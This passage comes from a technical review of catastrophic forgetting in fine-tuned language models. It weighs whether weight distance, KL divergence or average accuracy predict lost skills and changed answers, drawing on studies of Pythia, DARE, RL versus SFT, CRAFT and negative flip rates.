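The near absence of forgetting suggests that large early steps cause much of the forgetting seen otherwise. It is less direct evidence about ‖Δθ‖, because steps can cancel, so two runs with different step lengths can end equally far from the start. The experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient, so the proof does not cover them.

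### Weights that keep moving after outputs settle

Pretraining allows a different test because a single model's weights keep changing for a long time. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) compared changes in weights and outputs in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout their training.

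They ran each checkpoint over the same 10,000 texts and recorded the log-probability it gave to each whole text. These 10,000 numbers are the model's log-likelihood vector. To compare two models, they subtracted each model's average over the texts and each text's average over the models. They then used half the mean squared difference between the two resulting vectors to estimate the KL divergence.

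The estimated KL is half the variance, across texts, of the change in log-probability. Suppose a second model's log-probability is 2 nats higher than the first model's on half of the texts and 2 nats lower on the other half. The variance is 4, so the estimated KL is 2 nats per text. Kishino and colleagues divide by the average text length of 972 bytes and convert to bits, which gives about 0.003 bits per byte in this example. Like the small-update approximation for a single token, which has the same form, the formula is less reliable for models that differ greatly.

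They then took the checkpoint at step 120,000 as a starting point and followed the next 10,000 steps. Both the squared weight distance and the KL from the starting point grew roughly as a power of the number of steps, t:

squared weight distance ∝ t^c_w  and  KL ∝ t^c_q

The powers c_w and c_q are called diffusion exponents. A random walk has an exponent of 1. In five models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights, the exponent was between 0.83 and 1.1 for the weights and between 0.15 and 0.33 for the outputs. In the largest model, going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps multiplies the squared weight distance by about 8 and the KL by about 2. In the smallest model, the factors are about 13 and 1.4.

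If the weights had moved by small amounts in one fixed direction, KL would have been proportional to squared distance and the two exponents would have been equal. Kishino and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights give the same outputs, for instance because hidden units can swap places, so a long path through weight space maps to a small region of output space.

Small training steps rarely swap whole units, so a more plausible explanation, which the paper also mentions, is that the weights move in directions that barely affect the outputs. Late in pretraining, the loss pulls the weights back when they move in a sensitive direction but does little to stop them drifting in an insensitive one.

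This is strong evidence against a fixed conversion from weight distance to output change. It is weaker evidence against using distance to rank checkpoints from one run, because KL still increased with distance, though slowly. Fine-tuning may also behave differently, because pretraining keeps the same objective throughout, while fine-tuning introduces a new one that can specifically push the weights in directions that strongly affect the output.

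Kishino and colleagues also measured KL for several other kinds of change, including quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. For the last four kinds in the table, they used selections of publicly available models, and the figures are medians.

| Models compared | KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 |
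| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 |
| A model before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |

Pythia models trained from different seeds start with unrelated weights, and training does not bring those weights together. But their outputs differ only about a quarter as much as those of a typical model and its fine-tune. This may be partly because the test texts come from the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, so these models had all learned to predict similar text. The fine-tuned models also came from many different families. Even so, weight distance would not have predicted that models from different seeds would have the more similar outputs.

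Four-bit quantisation allows 16 different values and 8-bit allows 256, so 4-bit rounding should move the weights many times further, yet the KL is only about a tenth larger. Within each of three model families, 8-bit quantisation also shifted the log-likelihood vectors in nearly the same direction, with average cosines of 0.91 to 0.98. Random rounding errors would be unlikely to do this. Some systematic effect of the quantised format may therefore account for much of the change, in which case these figures are weak evidence about the effect of weight distance.

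### Removing part of an update

Another way to test size is to remove part of a finished update and see what the model can still do. In 2023, Yu and colleagues introduced DARE, a method that sets a random share p of the entries in Δθ to zero and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. Abro and Tahir recount that fine-tuned models tolerate losing 90% to 99% of the entries, which Yu and colleagues attributed to redundancy in the update.

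DARE can preserve an update's effect while increasing its L2 norm. With p = 0.9, about a tenth of the entries remain, and each is multiplied by ten. The expected squared length is therefore 0.1 × 100 = 10 times the original, so the update is about 3.2 times as long. With p = 0.99, it is about 10 times as long. The average value of each entry stays the same, and the random errors probably tend to cancel when a layer sums over thousands of weights.

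DARE is therefore better evidence against L2 distance as a predictor of behaviour than against the idea that updates need to be large. It does not settle whether the size of an update tracks forgetting, because a model can keep what it learned in fine-tuning and still lose something it learned earlier.

Abro and Tahir tried to recover older skills directly. They assume that the change in each weight matrix consists of a few strong directions that encode the new task, plus random noise from training. They compute the change's singular values and discard those below a threshold, which is about 2.86 times the median for a square matrix. In one 8,192 × 3,072 matrix from Llama-3.2-3B, 30 of the 3,072 singular values exceeded its threshold.

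They applied this filter to 14 fully fine-tuned models, seven based on Qwen3.5-4B and seven on Llama-3.2-3B. They tested each model on nine benchmarks, which gave 126 comparisons with the original models. Fine-tuning had lowered the score by at least 3 points in 30 comparisons and raised it by at least 3 points in 55. They also tried a simpler repair, halving the whole update by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

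| Repair | Lost skill recovered (%) | Accidental gains kept (%) | New-task accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out weak directions | 80.9 ± 5.0 | 73.1 ± 2.5 | 97.3 ± 0.2 |
| Halving the update | 76.3 ± 4.4 | 55.8 ± 2.7 | 97.5 ± 0.2 |

Halving an update doesn't change its direction, so the success of halving supports the view that forgetting depends on the update's size. If damage grew with the square of the distance, halving would remove 75% of it, close to the 76.3% observed. The match may be a coincidence, since benchmark scores do not follow KL exactly.

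The filter recovers about as much lost skill as halving the update and keeps more of the accidental gains, which suggests that the choice of directions also matters. But removing singular values also shortens the update, possibly by a different amount than halving does. A cleaner test would rescale both updates to the same norm before comparing them.

The largest recovery came after Qwen3.5-4B was trained to answer medical questions. Its score on GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. Filtering brought it back to 81.6% and halving to 85.9%, while medical accuracy stayed at about 75%. Because the fall was so steep and so easy to reverse, it may reflect a change in how the model answered more than a loss of arithmetic ability. Filtering also restored some refusals of harmful requests. Tuning a Llama model on WinoGrande lowered its refusal rate from 88.0% to 75.5%, and filtering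 raised it to 84.0%.

The results come from one training seed per model and task. Neither repair was always better. On a score combining old skills with the new task, filtering scored higher than halving in six of the seven Qwen comparisons and tied in the other, while halving scored higher in four of the seven Llama comparisons.

Prashant and colleagues got the opposite result from averaging with the original weights. Their averaged models lost 15.7 and 20.2 points of old skill, far more than ordinary fine-tuning. If the averaged and ordinary models came from the same fine-tunes, this would count strongly against the view that forgetting tracks update size, because a smaller update in the same direction did more harm. But the researchers chose settings and checkpoints separately for each method, aiming for high accuracy on the new facts. A model might have needed a much larger update before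 averaging to reach 82.5% accuracy afterward. Comparing several mixing proportions from a single fine-tune would show whether shrinking an update increases forgetting.

### Counting changed weights

In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues reported that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity in their own runs to rounding in a 16-bit number format, so sparsity may not explain why RL forgets less than SFT.

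The bfloat16 format keeps only about eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02 therefore leaves it unchanged, however many times the step is repeated. In a 32-bit format, ten such steps add up to 0.0001, enough to change the weight even if the developer later saves it in bfloat16. A weight of 0.001 would change at the first step in bfloat16, because neighbouring values there are only about 0.000008 apart. Which weights appear to change thus depends partly on how large they were.

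The 32-bit runs of Shenfeld and colleagues show that RL can work just as well without sparse updates. Rounding may not explain every sparse update that Mukherjee and colleagues observed, since the models and training settings may have differed. Repeating Mukherjee and colleagues' runs in 32 bits would test this.

Even a truly sparse update can change a model's behaviour substantially. Abro and Tahir cite Panigrahi and colleagues, who copied about 0.01% of a fine-tuned model's weights into the original model and recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the new task. So sparsity alone could not explain why RL forgets less. Number format also affects an update's norm, because rounding can erase many small changes and enlarge others to the nearest available value.

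### The starting model

The same weight change can do different amounts of damage to different models. Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to the same perturbation. In the Fisher formula, Δθ stays the same while ΔθᵀFΔθ grows. A distance that was safe for an early checkpoint may therefore be too large for a later one, even though both have the same architecture and size.

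This result can be reconciled with the Pythia results, where outputs became more stable as training went on. Late pretraining may mostly move the weights in directions that barely affect the outputs, while the outputs become more sensitive to movement in other directions. Further pretraining would then change the outputs little, but an arbitrary perturbation or a new training objective could change them a lot. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

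The optimiser used for pretraining also matters. Qu and colleagues pretrained two models with 561 million weights on about 11 billion tokens, one with Adam and the other with Muon, and then tuned both on encyclopedia text. Each model reached a lower perplexity when it was tuned with its pretraining optimiser. The best learning rate was lower when the optimisers differed. Qu and colleagues take this as evidence that a mismatch makes the model more sensitive to strong updates, but they measured how well the models learned the new text, not what they forgot.

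A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers might also explain the earlier Llama 2 result, since that model was pretrained with Adam, and Muon did more damage under LoRA despite moving the weights less. If so, the damage per unit of distance depends on the combination of starting model and optimiser.

Different models can also lose different skills from the same fine-tuning. In the experiment with invented authors, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 19.6 points on general knowledge and 9.4 on instruction following, while Llama-3-8B's fell by 3.6 and 21.7. The two models' average losses were nearly equal, so even a norm that predicted the average perfectly would not have revealed this difference.

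### Comparing like with like

Weight distance is most useful for comparing updates that start from the same base model and use the same optimiser, training method and number format. The Muon and Muon-PE runs on Llama 2-7B nearly meet these conditions. With full fine-tuning, Muon-PE moved the weights 14% further than Muon and lost 16% more commonsense points. With LoRA, it moved them 10% further and lost 8% more. In both pairs the larger update came with the larger loss, but two pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pattern did not hold when the LoRA comparison included Adam.

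The training method has to match because it determines which weights can change and which inputs depend on them. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) shows this with a 48-layer model that has a table of stored vectors for short token sequences. When Wu taught the model seven tasks by changing only the table, its internal representations of general mathematics text changed by 26%, compared with 64% and 97% for two ways of using LoRA. If a text uses none of the changed rows, the model's output for it stays exactly the same, however far those rows have moved. But later tasks overwrote rows that earlier tasks needed, and the model's prediction error on the earlier tasks rose about as much as with a single LoRA adapter trained on all seven. A norm over the whole table could not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

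The training data should be similar too, because the examples largely determine the direction of the update. A team that regularly retrains one model the same way could record the weight distance and forgetting for each update, and test a new version more thoroughly when its distance is unusually large. After changing the optimiser or the base model, the team would need new measurements, because the old distances would no longer show how much forgetting to expect.

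## Does output change on the new task forecast forgetting of older skills?

According to Shenfeld and colleagues' law, forward KL on new-task prompts predicts forgetting. This can hold only if changes in outputs on new inputs reliably come with matching changes on old ones. Later experiments by other groups have had mixed results.

### The exact quantity and its proxy

On the old task's own inputs, the link between KL and forgetting is partly a matter of algebra. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, derives it for forgetting in the sense of a rise in prediction error. At one position in a text, let y(v) be the true probability that token v comes next, p(v) the old model's probability and q(v) the new model's. The old model's expected error is −Σ y(v) ln p(v), and the update raises it by

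Σ y(v) ln [p(v)/q(v)] = KL(p‖q) + Σ [y(v) − p(v)] ln [p(v)/q(v)]

If the old model had learned the task perfectly, p equals y and the last term is zero. Forgetting then equals the average forward KL on the old task's texts, for any network and any size of update.

The last term matters when the old model was imperfect. Suppose the true probabilities of two tokens are (0.7, 0.3), the old model gave them (0.9, 0.1), and an update moves them to (0.75, 0.25). The KL from the old model to the updated one is 0.07 nats, but the prediction error falls by 0.15 nats because the old model was overconfident. KL is never negative, so it does not show whether an update made the predictions better or worse.

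The gap between KL and the rise in prediction error can be large in real models. Störk used LoRA to train two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion weights, on four kinds of text in turn. Prediction error on earlier kinds rose by 0.164 nats per token in the smaller model and 0.399 in the larger one. KL exceeded this rise by 0.14 to 0.23 nats per token. Störk attributes the gap to the reference models having converged on their training passages but not on the held-out passages used for the test.

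Benchmark scores are less directly tied to KL, since a model can become less sure of an answer and still get it right. KL only sets an upper limit on how far a score can fall. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) proves such a limit for any score between 0 and 1, and Luo and colleagues prove a similar one for lost reward. Both limits use KL on the old task's prompts, and KL on the new task is a proxy for that.

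### Equal change on the new task, unequal change on the old one

A model with two weights shows how the proxy can fail. It answers yes or no, and its score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no" by θ·x, where θ is the weights and x is the input. The starting weights are (1, −1). The new task has the input (1, 1), for which these weights make yes and no equally likely, and training must raise the score gap by 2. The old task has the input (0, 1), for which the model correctly answers no with a probability of 73%. Three training methods fit the new task equally well and differ only in which weights they can change.

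| Weights trained | Change in weights | KL on new task (nats) | KL on old task (nats) | Probability of "no" on old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (2, 0) | 0.43 | 0 | 73% |
| Both | (1, 1) | 0.43 | 0.11 | 50% |
| Second only | (0, 2) | 0.43 | 0.46 | 27% |

New-task KL is identical in all three cases, but the model keeps its old answer in one, is equally likely to give either answer in another, and switches to the other answer in the third. Weight distance doesn't predict the outcome either, because the harmless update and the most harmful one both have a length of 2.

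New-task KL predicts forgetting better within one method. If training changes only the second weight and stops halfway, at (0, 1), the KL is 0.12 on the new task and 0.11 on the old one. Finishing the training raises both to more than 0.4. Varying the training length of this method would show a close link between new-task KL and forgetting, but comparing the three methods at full length would show none.

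Hossen and colleagues express the missing condition as a factor c. For small updates, KL on each task is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, with F computed on that task's prompts, and c is an upper limit on the ratio of old-task KL to new-task KL under this approximation. If the ratio were the same for every update, the law would rank updates perfectly by old-task KL. Tangent-space overlap between the two tasks affects the ratio, but it need not be constant. They point out that c is unknown in advance, although a team that has stored some old prompts can estimate it.

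### A comparison of SFT and RL

*Retaining by Doing* tests the law on language models trained on one of three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), exam questions (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT used correct answers from a much larger model, Self-SFT used correct answers from the starting model, and the RL method was GRPO. The researchers measured forgetting as the average drop across five tests: the two tasks not used in training, a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests. For two small models, they also estimated forward KL from 100 new-task examples.

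| Model and new task | Self-SFT: KL | Self-SFT: points lost | SFT: KL | SFT: points lost | GRPO: KL | GRPO: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
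| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every row, as the law predicts. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six rows. Some of those gaps are small, such as 25.3 against 24.2 points, and could be noise. Across all 18 models, the Pearson correlation between KL and forgetting, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.52. It falls to 0.37 without the GRPO models, so the difference between RL and SFT accounts for part of the link.

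KL values also don't carry over from one task to another. GRPO on Countdown reached a KL of 70.6 in the Llama model with no loss of old skills, whereas the Qwen model lost 14 points on old skills after Self-SFT on MMLU, at a KL of only 3.0. A team that approved only updates with a KL below, say, 10 would have made the wrong choice both times. KL values above 1,000 are probably summed over whole answers. If so, tasks with long answers would tend to have larger values regardless of how much the model forgets.

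### Why RL forgot less

*Retaining by Doing* argues that on-policy training lets a model learn a new behaviour without moving probability away from old ones. The paper illustrates this with bell curves. The ideal distribution has two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The researchers trained simple models until their overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9.

A model with a single hump had to lose old knowledge to cover the new task. RL did slightly worse than SFT, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old hump compared with 0.64. When the model had a spare hump, RL forgot less than SFT. It moved the spare hump towards the target and left the old one almost untouched, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. But RL also began to forget when the spare hump started farther from the target, so on-policy training protects old knowledge only if the model already produces something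 close enough to the new behaviour.

Experiments on language models ruled out some alternative explanations. GRPO without its KL penalty forgot about as little as GRPO with it, except when Llama models learned instruction following. REINFORCE, a simpler RL method, also forgot little. On Countdown this is weak evidence, because REINFORCE improved Llama-3.1-8B by only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO, and a model that learns little can be expected to forget little. The MMLU result is stronger evidence, because REINFORCE gained 8.6 points there and lost nothing on other tasks, while SFT gained 11.1 and lost 38.5.

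Self-SFT is a problem for Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation of RL's small KL. By their lemma, a model's own correct answers are the nearest fully correct target. Self-SFT trains on these answers, up to five per prompt, yet its forward KL was 7 to 26 times that of GRPO. A nearby target is evidently not enough to keep the trained model close to the original. With so few samples, the model may have fitted the particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced forgetting, but the model learned less, even with ten passes over the data.

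This result is consistent with the law, because Self-SFT had both a large KL and a lot of forgetting. Generating fresh answers before each pass removed most of the forgetting in two Qwen models, with accuracy similar to or better than SFT's. The researchers conclude that training text needs to come from roughly the current model, and that text from the starting model is not enough.

### Learning from new documents

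In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested the law on models that were learning facts from documents. They used two collections: KUP, which has 5,000 invented news passages that contradict the models' existing knowledge, and BioASQ, which has 3,226 biomedical documents. They trained each model on each collection with six methods. For each model and collection, they then correlated the average KL per token on the training data with losses in instruction following and mathematics across the resulting models.

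| Model | Documents | Correlation with loss in instruction following | Correlation with loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Six models per case are too few to tell whether the apparent failure on BioASQ is real. At that sample size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to reach the usual 5% significance level, and none of the eight does. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample limits their analysis. The positive results are no more certain than the negative ones. When Qwen-2.5-7B learned from KUP, it lost 6.3 points in mathematics with LoRA and 21.6 to 25.4 with four other methods, so the LoRA model alone may account for much of the correlation in that case.

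Forgetting also varied less on BioASQ. Across the five fine-tuning methods, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 2.8 to 9.5 points in instruction following, compared with 4.8 to 16.8 on KUP. When outcomes are close together, noise in the benchmark scores affects the correlation more. Shenfeld and colleagues' toy experiments covered a far wider range, and a fit with a high R² over such a range can still predict poorly within a small part of it.

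One of the six methods trained on paraphrases written by the starting model. This made the training text closer to on-policy, but forgetting stayed about the same or got worse. On KUP, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score from 85.5% to 75.5%, while training on paraphrases lowered it to 49.9%. Like the Self-SFT results, this counts against relying on text from the starting model to limit forgetting.

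A single KL value also doesn't indicate which skills will suffer. After ordinary fine-tuning on KUP, Qwen-2.5-7B had lost 25.4 points in mathematics but gained 0.9 on a test of reasoning about long stories. Padmanabhan and colleagues found a better predictor, which was how much each skill had improved when developers trained the pretrained model to follow instructions and solve problems. They measured this improvement by comparing each model with its pretrained version. Fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that had improved most, with correlations across seven benchmarks of 0.83, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.56 in the four models. The improvement and the loss are both calculated from the same starting score, so errors in that score inflate the correlation somewhat, but the losses in mathematics and instruction following are too big for this to be the main cause.

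### Penalising change on the new task

If a smaller KL on the new task protects old skills, a penalty on that KL during training should reduce forgetting. This is a stronger test than a correlation, but it has also given conflicting results. Luo and colleagues' penalty did not reduce forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a KL penalty prevented most of the forgetting when Qwen-2.5-3B learned from KUP, but lowered accuracy on the new facts from 44.6% to 37.4%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same penalty increased the drop in instruction following by 3.2 points.

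Hossen and colleagues got a much better result with their method, CRAFT, which keeps a model's weights frozen and learns small edits to its hidden states, the vectors passed between layers. Similar tasks share a set of edits, and a KL penalty on the new task's data helps keep the model's outputs close to those the set currently produces. On a series of eight tasks, removing the penalty raised average forgetting from 0.4 to 5.3 points. Accuracy just after learning each task was almost the same with and without the penalty (46.3% and 46.1%), so it did not reduce forgetting simply by preventing learning. This comparison used one run per setting on a model with 1 billion weights. CRAFT also groups tasks with similar outputs, and new-task KL should be most informative for such tasks.

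### A negative correlation in *CRAFT*

In a longer series of 15 tasks, Hossen and colleagues found the opposite of what the law predicts. Eleven tasks joined an existing set of edits, and those with a larger KL caused less forgetting (Spearman −0.65, p = 0.03). The likely reason is that CRAFT does not keep the whole update. After training, it moves the shared edits only part of the way towards their newly trained values, by a share

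w = h/(h + k)

where k is the KL on the new task and h is a constant, set to 0.6. The task with the largest KL, 1.83, had a share of 0.25 and caused no forgetting. The largest losses, 2.6 to 5.0 points, came from tasks with shares between 0.54 and 0.80, which correspond to KLs of about 0.51 and 0.15.

Applying a fraction w of a small update multiplies its KL by about w², which gives a rough estimate of the change that remained after merging.

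| KL before merging (nats) | Share applied | Estimated KL after merging (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| 1.83 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Merging shrinks a twelvefold range to almost nothing, which leaves too little variation to test the law. The correlation therefore links forgetting in the merged model to the KL of a model that CRAFT never used.

Hossen and colleagues also report a correlation of +0.65 between forgetting and the share applied. This is the same result with its sign reversed, since the share always falls as KL rises. Varying h gives better evidence for their explanation because it changes the share separately from KL. On the eight-task series, raising h from 0.2 to 5 increased forgetting within shared sets from 0.5 to 9.4 points, and applying every update in full increased it to 13.1.

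CRAFT is built on the assumption that the law holds for ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption in *Denser ≠ Better*, their study of self-distillation. Good results from a method built on the law support it at most indirectly, because the method may work for other reasons.

### Which prompts, and which average

Even a correct law could appear to fail if the KL estimates are poor. Suppose an update shifts the model's output by 0.1 nats on 99% of prompts and by 50 nats on the other 1%. The average is about 0.6 nats, but a random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none from the 1% and giving an estimate of 0.1. Estimates from 100 examples, like those in *Retaining by Doing*, may therefore be inaccurate for updates that cause rare but severe changes.

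Per-token averages and per-answer totals can also rank updates differently. A change of 0.05 nats per token over a 10-token answer totals 0.5 nats, while 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens totals 5. The bound that Hossen and colleagues prove uses the total, over answers that the old model writes. Padmanabhan and colleagues used the average KL per token on the training data, where a model that has learned the new facts well must differ from the old one. A method that learns more may therefore have a higher KL on this measure without forgetting more.

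Prompts from the old task avoid this last problem, and Hossen and colleagues compared them with prompts from the new task. They forced pairs of tasks to share edits and recorded how much learning the second task damaged the first. Before the full training, they briefly trained the model on the second task and calculated a KL-based distance between its outputs and those produced with the shared edits. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the distance on the old task's prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with the damage (p = 0.007), compared with −0.24 on the new task's prompts. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the correlations were 0.14 and −0.13, and neither was significant. They measured the distance early in training rather than on the finished update, which may be why even the old task's prompts gave only a moderate forecast.

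## Does average output change tell which answers will change?

Suppose the old version of a model answers 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly and the new version answers 750. The average score rises by five percentage points. But the new version may have gained 110 correct answers and lost 60, and a user who relied on one of those 60 is worse off. The negative flip rate is then 60/700, or 8.6%.

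The two accuracies only loosely limit how many of the old right answers were lost. The new version gets 250 questions wrong, so it could have lost anywhere from none to 250. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, the expected number would be a quarter of 700, or 175.

Published rates use different denominators. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of answers that were right before. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which introduced the measure for image classifiers, divides by the number of all questions, so the same 60 losses give 6.0%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) points out that this second rate cannot exceed the new model's error rate, and therefore also reports the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, here 60/250, or 24%.

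### Lost answers behind a stable average

Work on this problem predates large language models. Felicio cites Milani Fard and colleagues, who studied prediction churn in 2016. Churn is the disagreement between a model and its retrained successor, and it counts every changed prediction, good or bad. In the example, churn is 170 questions (110 gained and 60 lost) plus any on which the model swapped one wrong answer for another.

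Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, measured negative flips in text classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks, then repeated the fine-tuning, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 84.1%, yet 4.3% of all questions were negative flips. Switching to BERT-large raised accuracy to 86.1% and produced 4.6% negative flips, hardly more than changing the seed did. Some negative flips therefore come from chance in training.

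A negative flip either happens or doesn't, so training cannot reduce the count by following a gradient. Xie and colleagues instead penalized the KL between the old and new predictions on training examples where the new model was currently making negative flips. With the same architecture, this cut the average rate by 30.6%, while a majority vote among five new models, trained without reference to the old one, cut it by 55.9%. With BERT-large, the penalty did better than the vote, at 36.3% against 20.6%. On two of the seven tasks, the BERT-base models trained with the penalty had more negative flips than those trained without it, so penalizing KL does not reliably reduce negative flips, even when the penalty is applied to the examples where they occur.

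For more recent models, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted lost and gained answers on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. A model that guesses can get a question right before an update and wrong after it without having forgotten anything. They estimate the share of questions lost in this way as

(1 − a_old)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_new)

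where a is accuracy and k is the number of options. The first factor estimates how many old right answers were lucky guesses, and the second is the new error rate. If the 1,000 questions had four options each, the estimate would be 0.3/3 × 0.25, or 25 questions, which leaves 35 of the 60 losses. The correction assumes that guesses before and after the update are independent. Two versions of one model probably lean towards the same options when they guess, in which case it subtracts too much.

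| Model and further training | Lost (% of questions) | Gained (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reasoning examples (OpenThinker3) | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| INTELLECT-2 (32 billion weights), RL | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The Llama model's gains and losses almost cancel out, although its answers to about a fifth of the questions switched between right and wrong. The losses also varied by subject. In mathematics the model lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%, while on two tests about sports and films it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%.

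Part of this is noise, because Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6 instead of decoding greedily. They suspect that training barely changed INTELLECT-2, so sampling may account for most of its 1.3% and 1.4%. Smaller models probably spread their probability across more answers, which would make their results noisier. Some losses also come from formatting. Several models trained to write code answered with a number when the test required an option letter, or put the answer inside a program.

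### Moving the weights part of the way back

If lost answers follow the size of an update, shrinking the update should bring some of them back. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, tried this on RoBERTa classifiers for voice-assistant requests, banking queries and news articles. They continued training each classifier after adding examples or whole new classes to its data, then averaged the old and new weights:

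θ = αθ_old + (1 − α)θ_new

Averaging the weights keeps the direction of Δθ and multiplies its length by 1 − α. Negative flips fell by up to a factor of three. In all but one experiment, some α above zero significantly reduced negative flips while matching the accuracy of a model retrained on all the data.

At α = 1 the model is the old model again and has no negative flips, so their number had to fall at some point. But many flips disappeared before the gain in accuracy did, so the improvement evidently did not require them. Within a single update, then, the length of the weight change does help to determine how many answers change.

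Harmon and colleagues found no such benefit in larger models. Mixing even a small share of the earlier weights into Qwen2.5-Coder-7B or OpenThinker3-7B lowered performance. The OpenThinker3 mixtures often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer, so they lost many of the earlier model's right answers even though their weights were closer to that model's. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the two sets of weights were too far apart to average. This is plausible because Schumann and colleagues' classifiers had at most 1,500 training examples, which may have changed their weights less, but neither study reports the distances needed to confirm it.

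### From divergence to changed tokens

Felicio measured how the average KL between two versions of a model relates to the number of decisions that change, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The nine kinds of alteration included rounding the weights, deleting some of them, removing layers and adding random noise. She compared each copy with its original on up to five collections of text.

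Flips grow roughly as the square root of KL. At each position the most probable token leads the runner-up by some gap in score, measured in nats. An alteration shifts this gap, and the top token changes only if the shift goes against the leader and exceeds the gap. Let ρ be the share of positions per nat of gap, for gaps close to zero. If shifts favour and hurt the leader equally often,

flip rate ≈ ½ρ × (average size of the shift)

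With a ρ of 0.1 and an average shift of 0.2 nats, 1% of top tokens change. Doubling a small alteration doubles the shift and the flip rate but quadruples the KL, because KL grows with the square of the alteration's size. The flip rate is therefore about b√KL, where b is a constant for a given model and text (Felicio calls it κ). When she fitted the power of KL to the data, the exponents lay between 0.46 and 0.58.

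The constant b ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across 54 combinations of model and text. At a KL of 0.02 nats, √KL is 0.141, so the flip rate could be from 1.8% to 8.0%.

Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over positions before taking the square root. Suppose one text has a KL of 0.02 at every position, while another has 0.2 at one position in ten and zero elsewhere. Both have an average KL of 0.02, but the average of the square roots is 0.141 in the first text and 0.045 in the second, so the second should have less than a third as many flips. Encyclopedia text is closer to the first. Solutions to school mathematics problems resemble the second, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens and the divergence is concentrated in a few.

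Total variation avoids the problem because it grows in proportion to the shift at every position. The ratio of flips to total variation had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore means that roughly 3% of top tokens change, whatever the model or text.

A simplified case explains why the ratio is close to one. If only two tokens are possible and the likelier one has probability p, a small shift of size d in the gap between their logits moves about p(1 − p)d of probability between them. Integrating p(1 − p) over all gaps from zero upwards gives ½. If gaps are spread evenly at density ρ, the average total variation is ½ρd, which equals the flip rate. In real text, narrow gaps are more common than wide ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. In Felicio's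 data, these two effects nearly cancelled.

### Where the quadratic range ends

The square-root rule held from about 0.001 to 0.25 nats. Rounding weights to between 8 and 5 bits kept the models inside this range. At 4 bits the median KL was 0.108 nats, but some models reached 0.75. Above 1 nat, copies had about 1.2 times as many flips as the rule predicts. Felicio tried a few 2-bit models, whose KL reached 8 to 18 nats. They changed 94% to 100% of their top tokens, so the flip rate could hardly rise further.

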